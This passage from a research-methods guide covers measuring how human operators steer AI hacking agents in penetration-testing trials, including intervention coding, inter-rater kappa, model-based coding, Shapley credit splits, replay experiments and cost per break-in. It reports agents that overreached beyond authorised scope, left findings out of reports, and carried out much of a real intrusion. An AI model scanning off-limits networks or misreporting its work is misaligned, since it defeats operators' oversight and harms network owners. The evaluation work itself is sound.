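| Permission decisions and their source | They separate live approvals from standing permissions | One setting can replace hundreds of approvals |
| Instruction files and settings | They may contain guidance that the operator never types during the session | Operators can edit them halfway through |
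| Timestamps | They put events in order and show how long the agent waited | Different machines' clocks disagree |
| Tokens and cost | They show how much computing each operator used | Totals may omit sub-agents |
| Session and sub-agent identifiers | They show which work happened in parallel | One participant may open many sessions |
| Screen recording | It shows reading, web searches and commands typed by hand | It misses phones and second computers |

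An agent's default log is unlikely to cover all of this. According to Anthropic's logging reference for Claude Code, the exported log leaves out the text of prompts unless someone switches it on, and shortens long tool inputs even then. Claude Code also sometimes starts a turn on its own, so the log can contain prompts that nobody typed. Counting every prompt would therefore overstate how often the operator intervened.

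It is easy to overlook the files of standing guidance that coding agents can load before work begins. People who use these instruction files may type less later. *Codified Context* (2026) describes 283 sessions on one software project that relied heavily on preloaded guidance, and over 80% of the human prompts were 100 words or shorter. An operator who writes two pages of testing advice into a file may hardly need to intervene, and a study of her prompts alone would miss most of her contribution. Researchers can classify each instruction in the file separately, as *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) did for 621 snapshots of such files from software projects.

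### Cutting the log into units

Yu and colleagues collected 277 agent logs, containing 106,593 records, from their 20 operators and divided them into units at every intervention. Each unit starts with an intervention, meaning something the operator contributes, and ends just before the next one or when the session ends. To judge how the agent responded, coders compared the direction of its testing before the intervention with what it did afterwards within the unit. The logs contained 1,131 interventions, or about one for every 94 records.

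Software can do much of the cutting. Claude Code gives each prompt an identifier and attaches it to every event until the next prompt. But when an operator approves or refuses a command, Claude Code doesn't assign a new identifier, so researchers have to add a cut at each live permission decision. They also have to remove the cuts at turns the agent started itself.

Counts of interventions depend on how operators divide their instructions into messages. One operator may put three instructions in one message, while another sends them as three messages in ten seconds. A sensible rule is to merge messages if the agent has done nothing between them. When an operator runs parallel sessions, an instruction should end the unit only in the session that receives it.

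### The codebook used by Yu and colleagues

Two security experts independently classified each of the 1,131 interventions. They recorded which of six activities was under way, from information gathering to reporting, and what the operator was trying to do. An intervention could have more than one type, so there are 1,362 type labels and the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Type | What the operator does | Interventions | Attack path unchanged afterwards |
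|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Sets or changes a target, method, priority or next step | 544 (48.1%) | 55% |
| Constrain | Limits targets or actions, or stops the agent | 243 (21.5%) | 54% |
| Inform | Supplies facts, such as an observation or a tool's output | 196 (17.3%) | 74% |
| Approve | Accepts a proposal or lets current work go on | 193 (17.1%) | 84% |
| Check | Asks for an update, an explanation or verification | 146 (12.9%) | 82% |
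| Correct | Points out an error or inconsistency | 40 (3.5%) | 80% |

The codebook also separates interventions that the operator started (517) from replies to an agent that had paused (614). Operators started 202 of the 243 interventions that constrained the agent, so an interface that let them respond only when the agent paused would have prevented most of these constraints.

The last part of the codebook describes the agent's response to an intervention. The agent *continues* if it stays on its current attack path or returns to it after a pause, *expands* if it adds another path while keeping the current one, and *redirects* if it leaves the current path for another. The agent continued after 739 interventions (65.3%), redirected after 351 (31.0%) and expanded after 41 (3.6%).

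The two-thirds of interventions coded "continue" may still have made a difference. For example, if an operator refuses a scan of an off-limits network and the agent carries on with its authorised work, the coders record "continue", even though the refusal prevented overreach. A redirection, meanwhile, may not be useful. One operator sent the agent to attack a network gateway, which failed, and the agent then got into the internal network by a different route. Whether it would have found that route anyway can't be determined from the codebook.

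### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two coders judge whether the attack path changed after each of 100 interventions and agree on 85 of them, some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

| | Coder B: unchanged | Coder B: changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: unchanged | 60 | 5 |
| Coder A: changed | 10 | 25 |

They agree on 60 + 25 = 85 interventions. Coder A chose "unchanged" 65 times and coder B chose it 70 times. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would both have chosen "unchanged" for 0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5% of interventions and "changed" for 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5%. Their expected agreement by chance is therefore 56%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 44 points that they achieved:

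κ = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most for rare labels. Two coders who each applied the label "correct" to a random 3.5% of interventions would agree about 93% of the time, but their kappa would be close to zero.

Yu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.750 for labels of the activity under way and 0.709 for labels of the agent's response. If both coders used the response labels about as often as the final counts suggest, a kappa of 0.709 would mean they agreed on roughly 86% of interventions. A third expert would then have helped settle the remaining 160 or so interventions, which means the 65.3% figure depends partly on how the three of them resolved those disagreements.

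For the types of intervention, they calculated a separate kappa for each of the six labels and averaged them, which gave 0.889. This is high, but one label could still be unreliable, since five labels at 0.95 and one at 0.58 would give almost the same average. A trial should report all six kappas, especially if its conclusions depend on a rare label.

### One coder and 72 codes

Tang and colleagues used a very different method for the chat assistant in their CTF. A single trained coder worked through 2,299 messages in 168 chat logs from 38 participants. The coder started with codes based on the survey questions and earlier research, then added new ones until 50 participant turns in a row required none. The coder next refined the definitions on 40 randomly selected logs, finalized the codebook, and did the main coding. The process took more than 170 hours and produced 9,312 uses of 72 codes.

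Besides intervention types, these codes cover the quality of each prompt, signs of expertise, the model's errors and whether the person or the model seemed to be leading. The coder applied some codes to single messages and others to an episode, meaning everything the participant and assistant did on one task. Episode codes depend less on how many messages someone types, but the coder has to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

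To test reliability, the coder waited 21 days and recoded 50 of the logs without seeing the earlier labels. Positive agreement was 0.74 for the codes used in the findings. This measure excludes the many places where a code appeared in neither round. For example, if the coder applied a code ten times in each round and seven of those places matched, positive agreement would be 0.7. A second index of overlap had a median of 0.79. Neither figure can be compared directly with kappa, which handles chance agreement differently.

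Agreement between one coder's two rounds is weaker evidence of correct coding than agreement between two coders. A coder who misunderstands a definition will probably misunderstand it again three weeks later, so the two rounds will match even though both are wrong. Tang and colleagues accept that their check measures consistency rather than correctness. A second coder would have to work from the written codebook, so any rule the first coder applied but never wrote down would show up as disagreement. Two coders can still share a mistake, particularly if they trained together.

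Using a single coder was reasonable for exploring what people do with a chat assistant, since having a second person apply all 72 codes would take a lot of work. But if a trial's main result depends on one of the codes, two people should code at least a random sample of the logs.

### A coded session

In this invented session, an operator supervises an agent on a closed practice network. The agent is already testing a customer portal when the extract begins. All labels follow Yu and colleagues' codebook.

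| | What happens | Type | Started by | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks whether to keep testing the portal, and the operator agrees | Approve | Agent | Continue |
| 2 | The operator asks what it has tried so far | Check | Operator | Continue |
| 3 | The operator mentions that the portal's test account has expired | Inform | Operator | Continue |
| 4 | The operator stops a slow search and sends the agent to the staff wiki instead | Constrain, steer | Operator | Redirect |
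| 5 | The agent lists three next steps, and the operator picks the one that adds a file server | Steer | Agent | Expand |
| 6 | The operator points out that the agent has confused two machines | Correct | Operator | Continue |
| 7 | The agent asks to scan a neighbouring network, and the operator refuses | Constrain | Agent | Continue |
| 8 | The operator asks, "Are you sure the wiki is finished?", and the agent leaves the file server and returns to the wiki | Check | Operator | Redirect |
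| 9 | The agent asks to continue with the wiki, and the operator agrees but wants proof of the last result | Approve, check | Agent | Continue |

Line 5 is hard to classify because the agent thought of the next step but the operator chose it. Yu and colleagues describe a similar choice from an agent's list as steering. Tang and colleagues code picking from a list of suggestions as "simple approval", which they group with other codes for the AI guiding the human. The same choice can therefore count as human leadership in one study and AI leadership in the other.

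How coders classify replies to a paused agent could make a large difference to the headline result. About 327 of the 544 steering interventions were such replies. If every one had only picked an option from the agent's list, and coders had called them all approvals, steering would have fallen from 48.1% of interventions to 19.2%. The true effect would be smaller, because some replies added a method or set priorities. A trial can avoid the problem by recording separately who proposed each step and who selected it.

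The operator's question on line 8 may be meant as an instruction. Under the codebook, coders judge the type from the operator's words and what came before them. Nothing earlier in the extract shows that she wanted the agent to go back, so "check" is the better label. If she had complained a minute earlier that the agent had abandoned the wiki too soon, "steer" would be reasonable.

Classifying line 8 as steering because the agent changed direction would make the results circular. Yu and colleagues found that the attack path changed after 44.5% of interventions that involved steering or constraining, compared with 16.1% of the others. If the coders had labelled ambiguous messages as steering whenever the agent changed direction, part of that gap would come from the labelling. The safest procedure is for one person to classify the operator's message without seeing the agent's response, and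 for someone else to then classify the response.

### What logs miss

An operator who reads every command and sees no reason to intervene produces almost the same log as one who has left the desk. Both logs show long stretches without interventions, although only the first operator was supervising the agent. A screen recording can help distinguish the two by showing whether the operator scrolled through the output. Researchers can also replay parts of the recording to the operator afterwards and ask what she was thinking, although people are likely to remember being more attentive than they were.

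Permissions granted in advance cause the opposite problem, because one decision can cover hundreds of later actions. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a guide to logging another of the company's agents, distinguishes actions the user approved, actions the user rejected, and actions that began automatically under existing permissions. Without the automatic category, an operator who had switched off approval requests would look like one whose agent never needed permission. The record of how closely an operator supervised should include the permissions she granted before the session, even though granting them isn't an intervention as defined here.

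Records of a session can miss outside help, such as a phone call to a friend, another chatbot or advice from the person at the next desk. Yu and colleagues recorded the screens of the test machines, but those recordings would not show a conversation on a phone. Tang and colleagues' contestants worked in teams, so an idea in a chat log may have come from a teammate. The researchers compared the submissions with the chat logs to work out who had earned each flag, but they accept that some individual scores may still include team effort.

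Even a complete log can be hard to use. Yu and colleagues kept 2,250 files from sessions with 20 operators, about 112 per operator, and the evidence for a single finding was often spread over several files. The operators' submitted reports could not replace these files. One report attributed stolen login details to the wrong machine, and agents sometimes left earlier discoveries out of their reports until an operator reminded them.

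Files can also disappear. The 283 sessions in *Codified Context* were spread over 1,457 history files, and a cache cleanup had deleted some of the early ones. Copying records to a separate machine as they appear prevents such losses and keeps the agent from altering its own log. It is much easier to link each finding to the relevant entries during the trial than months later.

### Using a model as the coder

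At the rate Yu and colleagues observed, a trial with 200 operators would produce about 11,000 interventions. Researchers may want to use a language model to classify them, but they need people to check its accuracy.

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine human coding with software. The researchers classified 32,924 steps taken by agents that were looking for software flaws. Two people first coded every step in 20 of the 200 runs (κ = 0.81). The researchers used those labels to write automatic rules, applied the rules to all the runs, and had a model review the results. The review showed that when agents read code to test a suspected flaw, the rules often misclassified the step as general reading.

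Correcting the problem changed only 9.5% of the labels, but it raised the share of tokens attributed to reasoning about flaws from 4.8% to 17.3%. A seemingly tolerable error rate can therefore badly distort a result if most of the errors go in the same direction.

After fixing the final labels, Lu and colleagues had two people code 200 randomly chosen steps without seeing those labels. The automatic labels matched the people's agreed answer for 94% of the steps. They also tested 100 extra cases from the boundary that had caused trouble, and 96% of those matched.

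A model that labels one set of logs accurately may do worse on another. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a model's labels for agents' actions with those of three people. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.881 to 0.984 on one programming benchmark and from 0.758 to 0.965 on another. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a model for the messier task of labeling how real sessions went wrong, and the model's accuracy against expert labels averaged 82%. Researchers should validate the model on their own codebook and logs.

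Classification accuracy can also depend on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, tested several models and prompts against expert labels and used the best combination for the full set. The top score in such a comparison is partly luck, so it is wise to measure the chosen combination's accuracy again on examples not used in the comparison.

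Agreement between models is a weaker test, because models can share a misunderstanding. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) had three models classify the same 100 sessions, which shows how much the labels depend on the choice of model.

That study labeled each message only by its main purpose. *Programming by Chat* (2026) allowed several labels per message, because developers often do more than one thing in a message. Several labels suit a hacking trial better, since a single label for line 4 of the coded session would leave out either the stop or the new target. *Programming by Chat* also refined its codebook by reviewing 40 messages from each subcategory. Sampling from each subcategory is useful for rare labels, because a random sample of 200 interventions like those in Yu and colleagues' trial would include only about seven corrections.

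The human check should also cover every condition in the trial, because the model's accuracy may differ between them. Suppose half of the interventions in each of two conditions are steering. The model recognises 90% of them in the condition where operators write long messages, but only 70% in the one where they write a few words. If it never labels other interventions as steering, the measured steering rates will be 45% and 35%, and the 10-point difference will be due entirely to the model's errors.

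Short units make these checks feasible. In its study of Claude Code users, Anthropic instead had a model read whole sessions, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each to the person or the agent. The company notes that such sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. It did check some other labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions that the model classified as writing or changing code contained code changes. This doesn't show that the model attributed decisions correctly.

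### Why more interventions can go with higher scores

In Yu and colleagues' trial, operators who intervened more tended to score higher. The rank correlation was 0.70, but with only 20 operators, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The correlation between interventions and the number of findings was similar (0.74). These correlations don't show that intervening helps, because skill or success may have led operators to intervene more.

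The activity codes suggest how success could lead to more interventions. Operators made 209 of the 1,131 interventions while organising and reporting results, and someone with 25 findings has more to report than someone with five. Suppose each finding leads to three messages about how to write it up, and no message helps the agent find anything. An operator with five findings would intervene 15 times, and one with 25 would intervene 75 times. Interventions and findings would be perfectly correlated, even though the interventions had no effect on the findings.

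Operators made another 346 interventions while extending access they already had, so getting further probably gave them more occasions to intervene. An operator who gives up early has fewer findings and less time to intervene.

Skill could also bias the comparison in either direction. In Anthropic's data, users rated as experts succeeded more often than novices and got more actions out of each prompt. If skilled hackers also need fewer messages for the same work, skill would lower the correlation and could hide a real benefit from intervening.

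Researchers can remove some of these problems by excluding interventions about reporting, or by counting only interventions made in the first hour and comparing them with later results. Neither method removes the effect of skill, because that requires randomly assigning the level of supervision.

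## Dividing credit between operator and agent

Even with a session log of every message and command, it can be unclear how much of the result to credit to the operator. "Credit" can mean who performed the actions, whose presence changed the result, or whose input was decisive in a particular run, and these can conflict.

### Three meanings of credit

In an invented lab exercise, an agent runs 400 commands and captures the flag. Its operator sends four approvals and one instruction to stop guessing passwords and read a notes file the agent downloaded earlier.

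Credit can be divided by who performed the actions, and the agent performed nearly all of them. Anthropic's estimate that an agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in one real intrusion is about credit in this sense.

One way to divide credit is to compare how much the success rate would fall without the operator and without the agent. Suppose that over many attempts, people succeed 10% of the time unaided, the agent succeeds 60% of the time alone, and the two together succeed 65% of the time. Removing the operator would lower the success rate by 5 percentage points and removing the agent would lower it by 55, so by this measure the agent's presence matters far more.

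Researchers can test whose input was decisive in this run by restarting the agent many times from the moment before the fifth message. Suppose it succeeds in 90% of restarts with the message and 10% without it. The operator's message was then decisive, even though operators add only 5 percentage points on average. The average is small because the agent usually reads the notes file without help, but in this run it didn't.

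Counting actions is the easiest of these measurements but the least informative about causes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent tricked into paying a refund. The agent decides to pay at one step and calls the refund tool at the next, so blaming the tool call overlooks the earlier decision. Similarly, a hacking agent may run the command that opens the file containing a password even though the operator thought of looking there.

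These measurements don't determine who is responsible. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that records of who contributed what can be evidence about accountability but can't resolve it. A person who orders a burglary is just as guilty when another party does all the work.

### The Shapley value

If each party's credit is the amount the result would drop without them, the agent's credit is D − U and the operator's is D − A. These usually don't add up to the joint result. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 65% of operators reached the internal network. Removing the agent would lower that by 50 percentage points and removing the operator would lower it by 65, so the two credits total 115 points, more than the 65 achieved jointly.

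The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, produces shares that do add up. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, credits each with the change in the result when it joins, and averages over every possible order. With two parties there are only two orders:

operator's credit = ½ [U + (D − A)]

agent's credit = ½ [A + (D − U)]

The formulas assume that nothing happens if there is neither a person nor an agent.

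*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies together. The credits must add up to the joint result (efficiency). A party that never changes the result gets nothing (nullity), and parties that always make the same difference get equal credit (symmetry). A party's credit for two results combined must equal the sum of its credits for each (additivity).

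The table applies the formulas to the trial.

| | Reached the internal network | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Person unaided (U) | 0.15 | 26.75 |
| Agent alone (A) | 0 | 76 |
| Person directing the agent (D) | 0.65 | 65.95 |
| Operator joins first (U) | 0.15 | 26.75 |
| Operator joins second (D − A) | 0.65 | −10.05 |
| **Operator's credit** (average) | **0.40** | **8.35** |
| Agent joins first (A) | 0 | 76 |
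| Agent joins second (D − U) | 0.50 | 39.20 |
| **Agent's credit** (average) | **0.25** | **57.60** |

The operator gets 62% of the credit for reaching the internal network but only 13% of the credit for the score.

The reversal occurs because subtracting one formula from the other leaves U − A, so with two parties, whoever does better alone always gets more credit. The joint result affects only the total credit to be shared. The agent alone outscored most unaided people, but a few of those people got further into the network than it did.

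The pair's result for internal access was much higher than the sum of the person's and the agent's separate results (0.65 compared with 0.15). The pair's score was much lower than the sum of their separate scores (65.95 compared with 102.75), partly because a person and an agent often find the same weaknesses, and a pair can count each one only once.

### What a single autonomous run can support

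The agent's zero success rate when working alone comes from a single run. If its true chance of getting in alone is p, the operator's credit is 0.40 − p/2 and the agent's is 0.25 + p/2. At p = 0.30 the shares swap, with 0.25 for the operator and 0.40 for the agent. An agent with a 30% success rate would fail a single run 70% of the time, so the trial can't show which split is right.

The operator's and agent's shares are equal at p = 0.15. If the agent had failed all 20 of 20 attempts, its true success rate would probably be below 14%, just low enough for the operator's share to be larger if the other two rates were exact. They aren't exact, and the unaided rate is based on three people.

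The conclusion that the agent deserves more credit than the operator is somewhat safer for score. The agent scored 76 working alone, and its average would have to be below 26.75 for the operator to get more credit. But operators' scores with the same agent varied enormously, so the agent's single score could also be far from its average.

### Credit and alternative routes

Two of the three unaided people who reached the internal network went through a network gateway, and no operator working with the agent succeeded that way. Researchers could calculate credit separately for the gateway and for all other routes. The success rates through the gateway are 0.10 for unaided people, 0 for the agent alone and 0 for operator and agent together, so the operator gets 0.05 and the agent gets −0.05. For the other routes, the operator gets 0.35 and the agent gets 0.30. The sums are again 0.40 for the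 operator and 0.25 for the agent, as additivity requires.

The negative credit may mean that having an agent led people away from a route that worked, but two successes are too few to be confident of this. Doron-Arad and Mossel exclude such cases by assuming that adding a party never makes the result worse. The mean scores also violate this assumption, because the pair scored lower than the agent alone. The formula can still be used when the assumption fails, but a party's credit can then be negative. The operator's credit for score would have been negative if the average unaided score had been below 10.05.

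The main question is whether credit should depend only on the route actually taken to a result or also on routes not taken. A rule that satisfies efficiency and additivity provably can't take the unused routes into account once the value of each party's contribution to the actual route is fixed. Paying people according to such a rule can reward them for choosing a worse route. Suppose an operator can take a route worth 100 points that the agent would have completed alone, or one worth 10 points that only she can complete. Under the Shapley value, she gets no credit for the first and 10 points for the second, so she earns more by choosing the second. A trial that pays for performance should therefore pay for the joint result.

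Shapley credit is also the wrong number to use when deciding whether to give people access to an agent. If a developer withheld this agent, the share of similar testers reaching this network would fall by 50 percentage points, the total uplift, rather than by the 25 points credited to the agent.

### Replaying a run from a saved state

Average credit can't show whether a particular message mattered. Researchers can test that by restarting the agent several times from a saved state, with and without the message, and comparing the success rates.

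In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use this method to test corrections to failed runs in a simulated office. They restore the environment to its state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a proposed correction, and let the same agent continue from there, five times. They also replay the original action five times as a placebo, because an agent may recover on a second try without any correction. The score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the placebo.

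The same method would work for an operator's messages:

1. During the trial, the lab saves the target network, the agent's machine and the whole conversation before each message.
2. Researchers choose which messages to test by a rule they fixed beforehand, such as a random sample, so that they don't pick only the ones that came before a breakthrough.
3. They restart the agent 20 times with the message and 20 times without it. It then runs without further human input until the time limit.
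4. They compare the two success rates.

Suppose that after three hours an operator tells an agent to leave one web application and try another. The agent reaches the internal network in 14 of 20 restarts with the message and 4 of 20 without it. The message raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23 to 77.

Repeats are essential because the model's choices are partly random. According to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), one pair of continuations can't establish what a single action contributed. Even five restarts with a message and five without it may be too few to judge that message. If four of the five succeeded with it and one of the five without it, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in five if the message had no effect. Canale and Soulis could use five because they averaged over 62 failed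 runs.

Comparing the restarts without the message to the original run would be a mistake, because the original may have succeeded partly by luck. Canale and Soulis discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because the outcome changed in more than one of five restarts. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a trial that did the same would lose the sessions with the most uncertain outcomes.

#### Restoring the state

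A saved copy of a test environment may leave something out. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

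The saved copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed all the differences. The final outcomes had matched throughout, so a check on success alone would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program instead of a language model, so their test doesn't show how much such errors would affect a real agent. They recommend also replaying the unedited run and reporting how closely it matches the original.

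Restoring a practice network could lose some of its state, including clocks, login sessions and counts of failed passwords. Researchers can't reset live defenders, who would remember the previous attempt, and they can't replay an intrusion into a real company. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope for this reason. Replays can also differ because models that run on a developer's servers may give different answers to identical inputs.

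#### Choosing what to compare

Removing a message is straightforward if the agent was still working when the operator sent it. But more than half of the interventions in the trial by Yu and colleagues were replies to a paused agent. If researchers delete a reply, the agent keeps waiting, so they need a substitute such as "continue as you think best". The measured value of the reply then depends on the substitute, since a reply that was decisive compared with silence may add nothing over a standard one.

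The operator's later messages are harder to handle because they may depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, "now explore from that machine" makes no sense in a restart where the agent never reached the machine. Cutting all later messages from both sets of restarts avoids this problem, but the comparison then shows only how the tested message affects an agent that gets no more help. Without that message, the operator might have given the same advice ten minutes later. Asking new operators to take over from the saved state would account for this possibility, but it would require many more participants.

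Success may also require two inputs together, such as the operator's hint and a password the agent found. Removing either would then reduce the success rate to zero, so each would appear fully responsible. Shah treats the steps of a run as the parties and shows that Shapley values can divide credit in this case. In a simulated example where a failure required two steps, those two steps got credits of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step got about zero.

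However, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) found that Shapley-style averaging diluted the credit for decisive moves and rewarded steady behaviour such as maintaining consensus. A trial should therefore report average credit and the effects of individual messages separately.

### Decisive inputs in the trial

Yu and colleagues did not replay their sessions, but the logs contain good candidates for replay, including the two sessions in which an agent reported that it had run out of options. In one, the operator insisted on a broader search, and the agent then reached the internal network. In the other, the agent had a foothold but couldn't get any deeper, and the operator accepted its report and stopped.

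Persistence may not explain the difference, because the two agents were in different situations. The second may have had no way to get inside. Replay could test this by restarting the second agent 20 times with an instruction to search more widely. If 12 restarts got inside, accepting the agent's verdict was a serious mistake, but if none did, stopping probably made no difference to the outcome.

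Replaying the first session to measure the operator's contribution requires choosing what replaces the operator's request to continue. If the agent stops, it has no chance of success, so any encouragement will look decisive by comparison. A better replacement is an automatic reply that tells the agent to keep looking whenever it gives up. If this works as well as the operator's request, a few lines of software could supply what the operator contributed, but if the request works better, its content or timing mattered.

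Some of the other interventions drew on knowledge that an automatic reply wouldn't have. One operator recognized from experience that an attempted break-in was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the fault, changed its approach and eventually gained full control of an internal machine. Another operator stopped a slow round of password guessing and prioritized other targets.

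The agent could also supply the decisive input. In one session, the operator misread information about how the networks were connected, and the agent's correction led the operator to change the later tests. In another, the agent proposed a way to test whether the internal networks were reachable, the operator authorised it, and it worked. The operator's permission was also necessary if the agent would otherwise have waited for it.

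The same two sessions also differed in overreach. The operator who accepted that nothing was left had also declared some targets off-limits, and the agent obeyed. The other agent, which broke through after its operator insisted that it keep searching, overreached later in the session, although it had earlier refused to test networks outside the scope. Replays should therefore record overreach as well as success.

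### The scaffold's author

The agent's share of the credit belongs to at least two contributors, whoever built the model and whoever built the scaffold. When Tang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in four scaffolds, it solved four times as many challenges in the best one as in the worst.

The Shapley value can divide credit for an upgrade between the model and the scaffold by averaging what each adds when it is upgraded first and when it is upgraded second. Haiku 3.5, the weaker model, solved 1 challenge in the Cybench scaffold and 3 in the proprietary one, while Sonnet solved 3 and 12. Upgrading both the model and the scaffold added 11 challenges, and each gets credit for (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5. A scaffold's credit depends heavily on which scaffold it replaces. If the starting point is the NYU scaffold instead, Haiku solves 3 challenges in either scaffold and Sonnet solves 7 or 12, so the model gets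 (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 and the scaffold gets (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5.

Researchers can include the operator too if the trial has a chat condition, since a chatbot is roughly a model without the scaffold's tools. Assume that a model or a scaffold achieves nothing by itself and that a scaffold without a model doesn't help a person. Averaging over the six possible orders then gives:

operator = U/2 + C/6 + (D − A)/3

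model = (C − U)/6 + A/6 + (D − U)/3

scaffold = A/6 + (D − C)/3

The table uses the invented rates from earlier: 10% unaided, 20% with chat and 60% directing the agent. Each column adds up to 60 points, apart from rounding.

| Party | Credit if the agent alone succeeds 50% of the time | Credit if it succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 11.7 | 26.7 |
| Model | 26.7 | 19.2 |
| Scaffold | 21.7 | 14.2 |

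With only two parties, the operator would have got 10 and 32.5 points. Counting the model and the scaffold separately changes the operator's credit even though the operator did nothing differently, so a report has to name the parties before dividing the credit.

Studies of coding agents disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variation in agents' ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing of the two, based on runs in which each model was used with several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. But Zhang and colleagues, who want researchers to disclose their scaffolds, cite a benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

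These results can all be right, because the share of variation attributed to models or scaffolds depends on which ones the researchers included. If the scaffolds are similar, the choice between them will seem unimportant. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the direction of a scaffold's effect can change with the model. It also describes a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Researchers usually make that connection in a trial, so they may deserve some of the credit given to the scaffold.

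### When pairs beat the better partner

The trial by Yu and colleagues fits a pattern from research on other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports these results according to which partner was stronger. Combining the two gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was. In the hacking trial, unaided people did better than the agent alone on internal access, and operators working with the agent did better than either. On score, the agent alone did better than both unaided people and operators.

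The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis, limited to generative AI, that AI agents update automatically. Its first results, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), cover 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Better AI has not closed that second gap, at least in the published experiments.

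The second figure is less certain because it uses only the 171 effects from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked the automated process on only 30 papers at each stage. Chance would also tend to make the figure slightly negative, because in a small experiment whichever partner scores higher has probably had some good luck, and the pair is compared with that inflated score.

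Pairs did better relative to the stronger partner when they divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks. Directing an agent is a division of labour, so there is some reason for optimism about operators. However, the experiments with divided labour may have differed from the others in other ways.

Conversation may help as well. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people answering questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, people who received one-way advice with explanations did worse than people alone on every item the AI got wrong.

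Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. At least 38% of the variation in people's skill with AI could not be predicted from their skill alone. If this holds for hacking, choosing operators by their unaided results would miss some of the best ones. However, the study used multiple-choice questions, and answering those is very different from supervising an agent for eight hours.

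*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) attributes a human-AI team's gains over its better member alone to each partner's ability to correct the other's errors. It describes a "dominance trap" when the AI is very strong. This makes sense because the person then has few errors to correct and many chances to overrule a right answer.

The choice of tasks can therefore determine who gets the credit. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, built programming tasks that required collaboration and rejected any type of task that existing models could solve more than occasionally. AI alone solved 0.67%, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. The Shapley formula gives people 24.7 of the 31.1 points and the AI 6.4. That division is fair for those tasks, but Luo and colleagues had already ensured that the AI alone would score low by the way they selected them.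 Tasks that every agent can solve would shift credit toward the AI.

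## Choosing outcomes, repeated runs and sample sizes

Most of the trials and contests described so far measured how well one person did against one set of targets. That made sense when people typed every command themselves. An operator can now start several agents and divide her attention among them, so she may break into more targets overall even if she succeeds less often on each one.

### Outcomes for an operator with many agents

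Suppose an operator who closely supervises one agent for eight hours breaks into the target network 65% of the time. If she instead splits the eight hours among ten agents, each attacking a different network, each succeeds 30% of the time. Her time costs $60 an hour, and model fees are $7.50 per run.

| | One network | Ten networks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per network | 65% | 30% |
| Expected successes | 0.65 | 3 |
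| Successes per operator-hour | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Total cost | $488 | $555 |
| Cost per success | $750 | $185 |

Running ten agents cuts the success rate by more than half but produces more than four times as many break-ins. A criminal who will rob anybody would therefore prefer to attack ten networks, while someone who wants one particular company's data would prefer to concentrate on one.

Success per operator-hour is the number of verified successes divided by the hours the operator spent working. If an agent runs overnight while its operator sleeps, those hours don't count, so researchers should report the elapsed time separately.

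Cost per success is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, each participant received about $150, and model fees added about $7.50 per operator. Reaching the internal network therefore cost about $240 per successful operator and $1,000 per successful unaided participant. The $1,000 figure is very uncertain because only three unaided participants succeeded.

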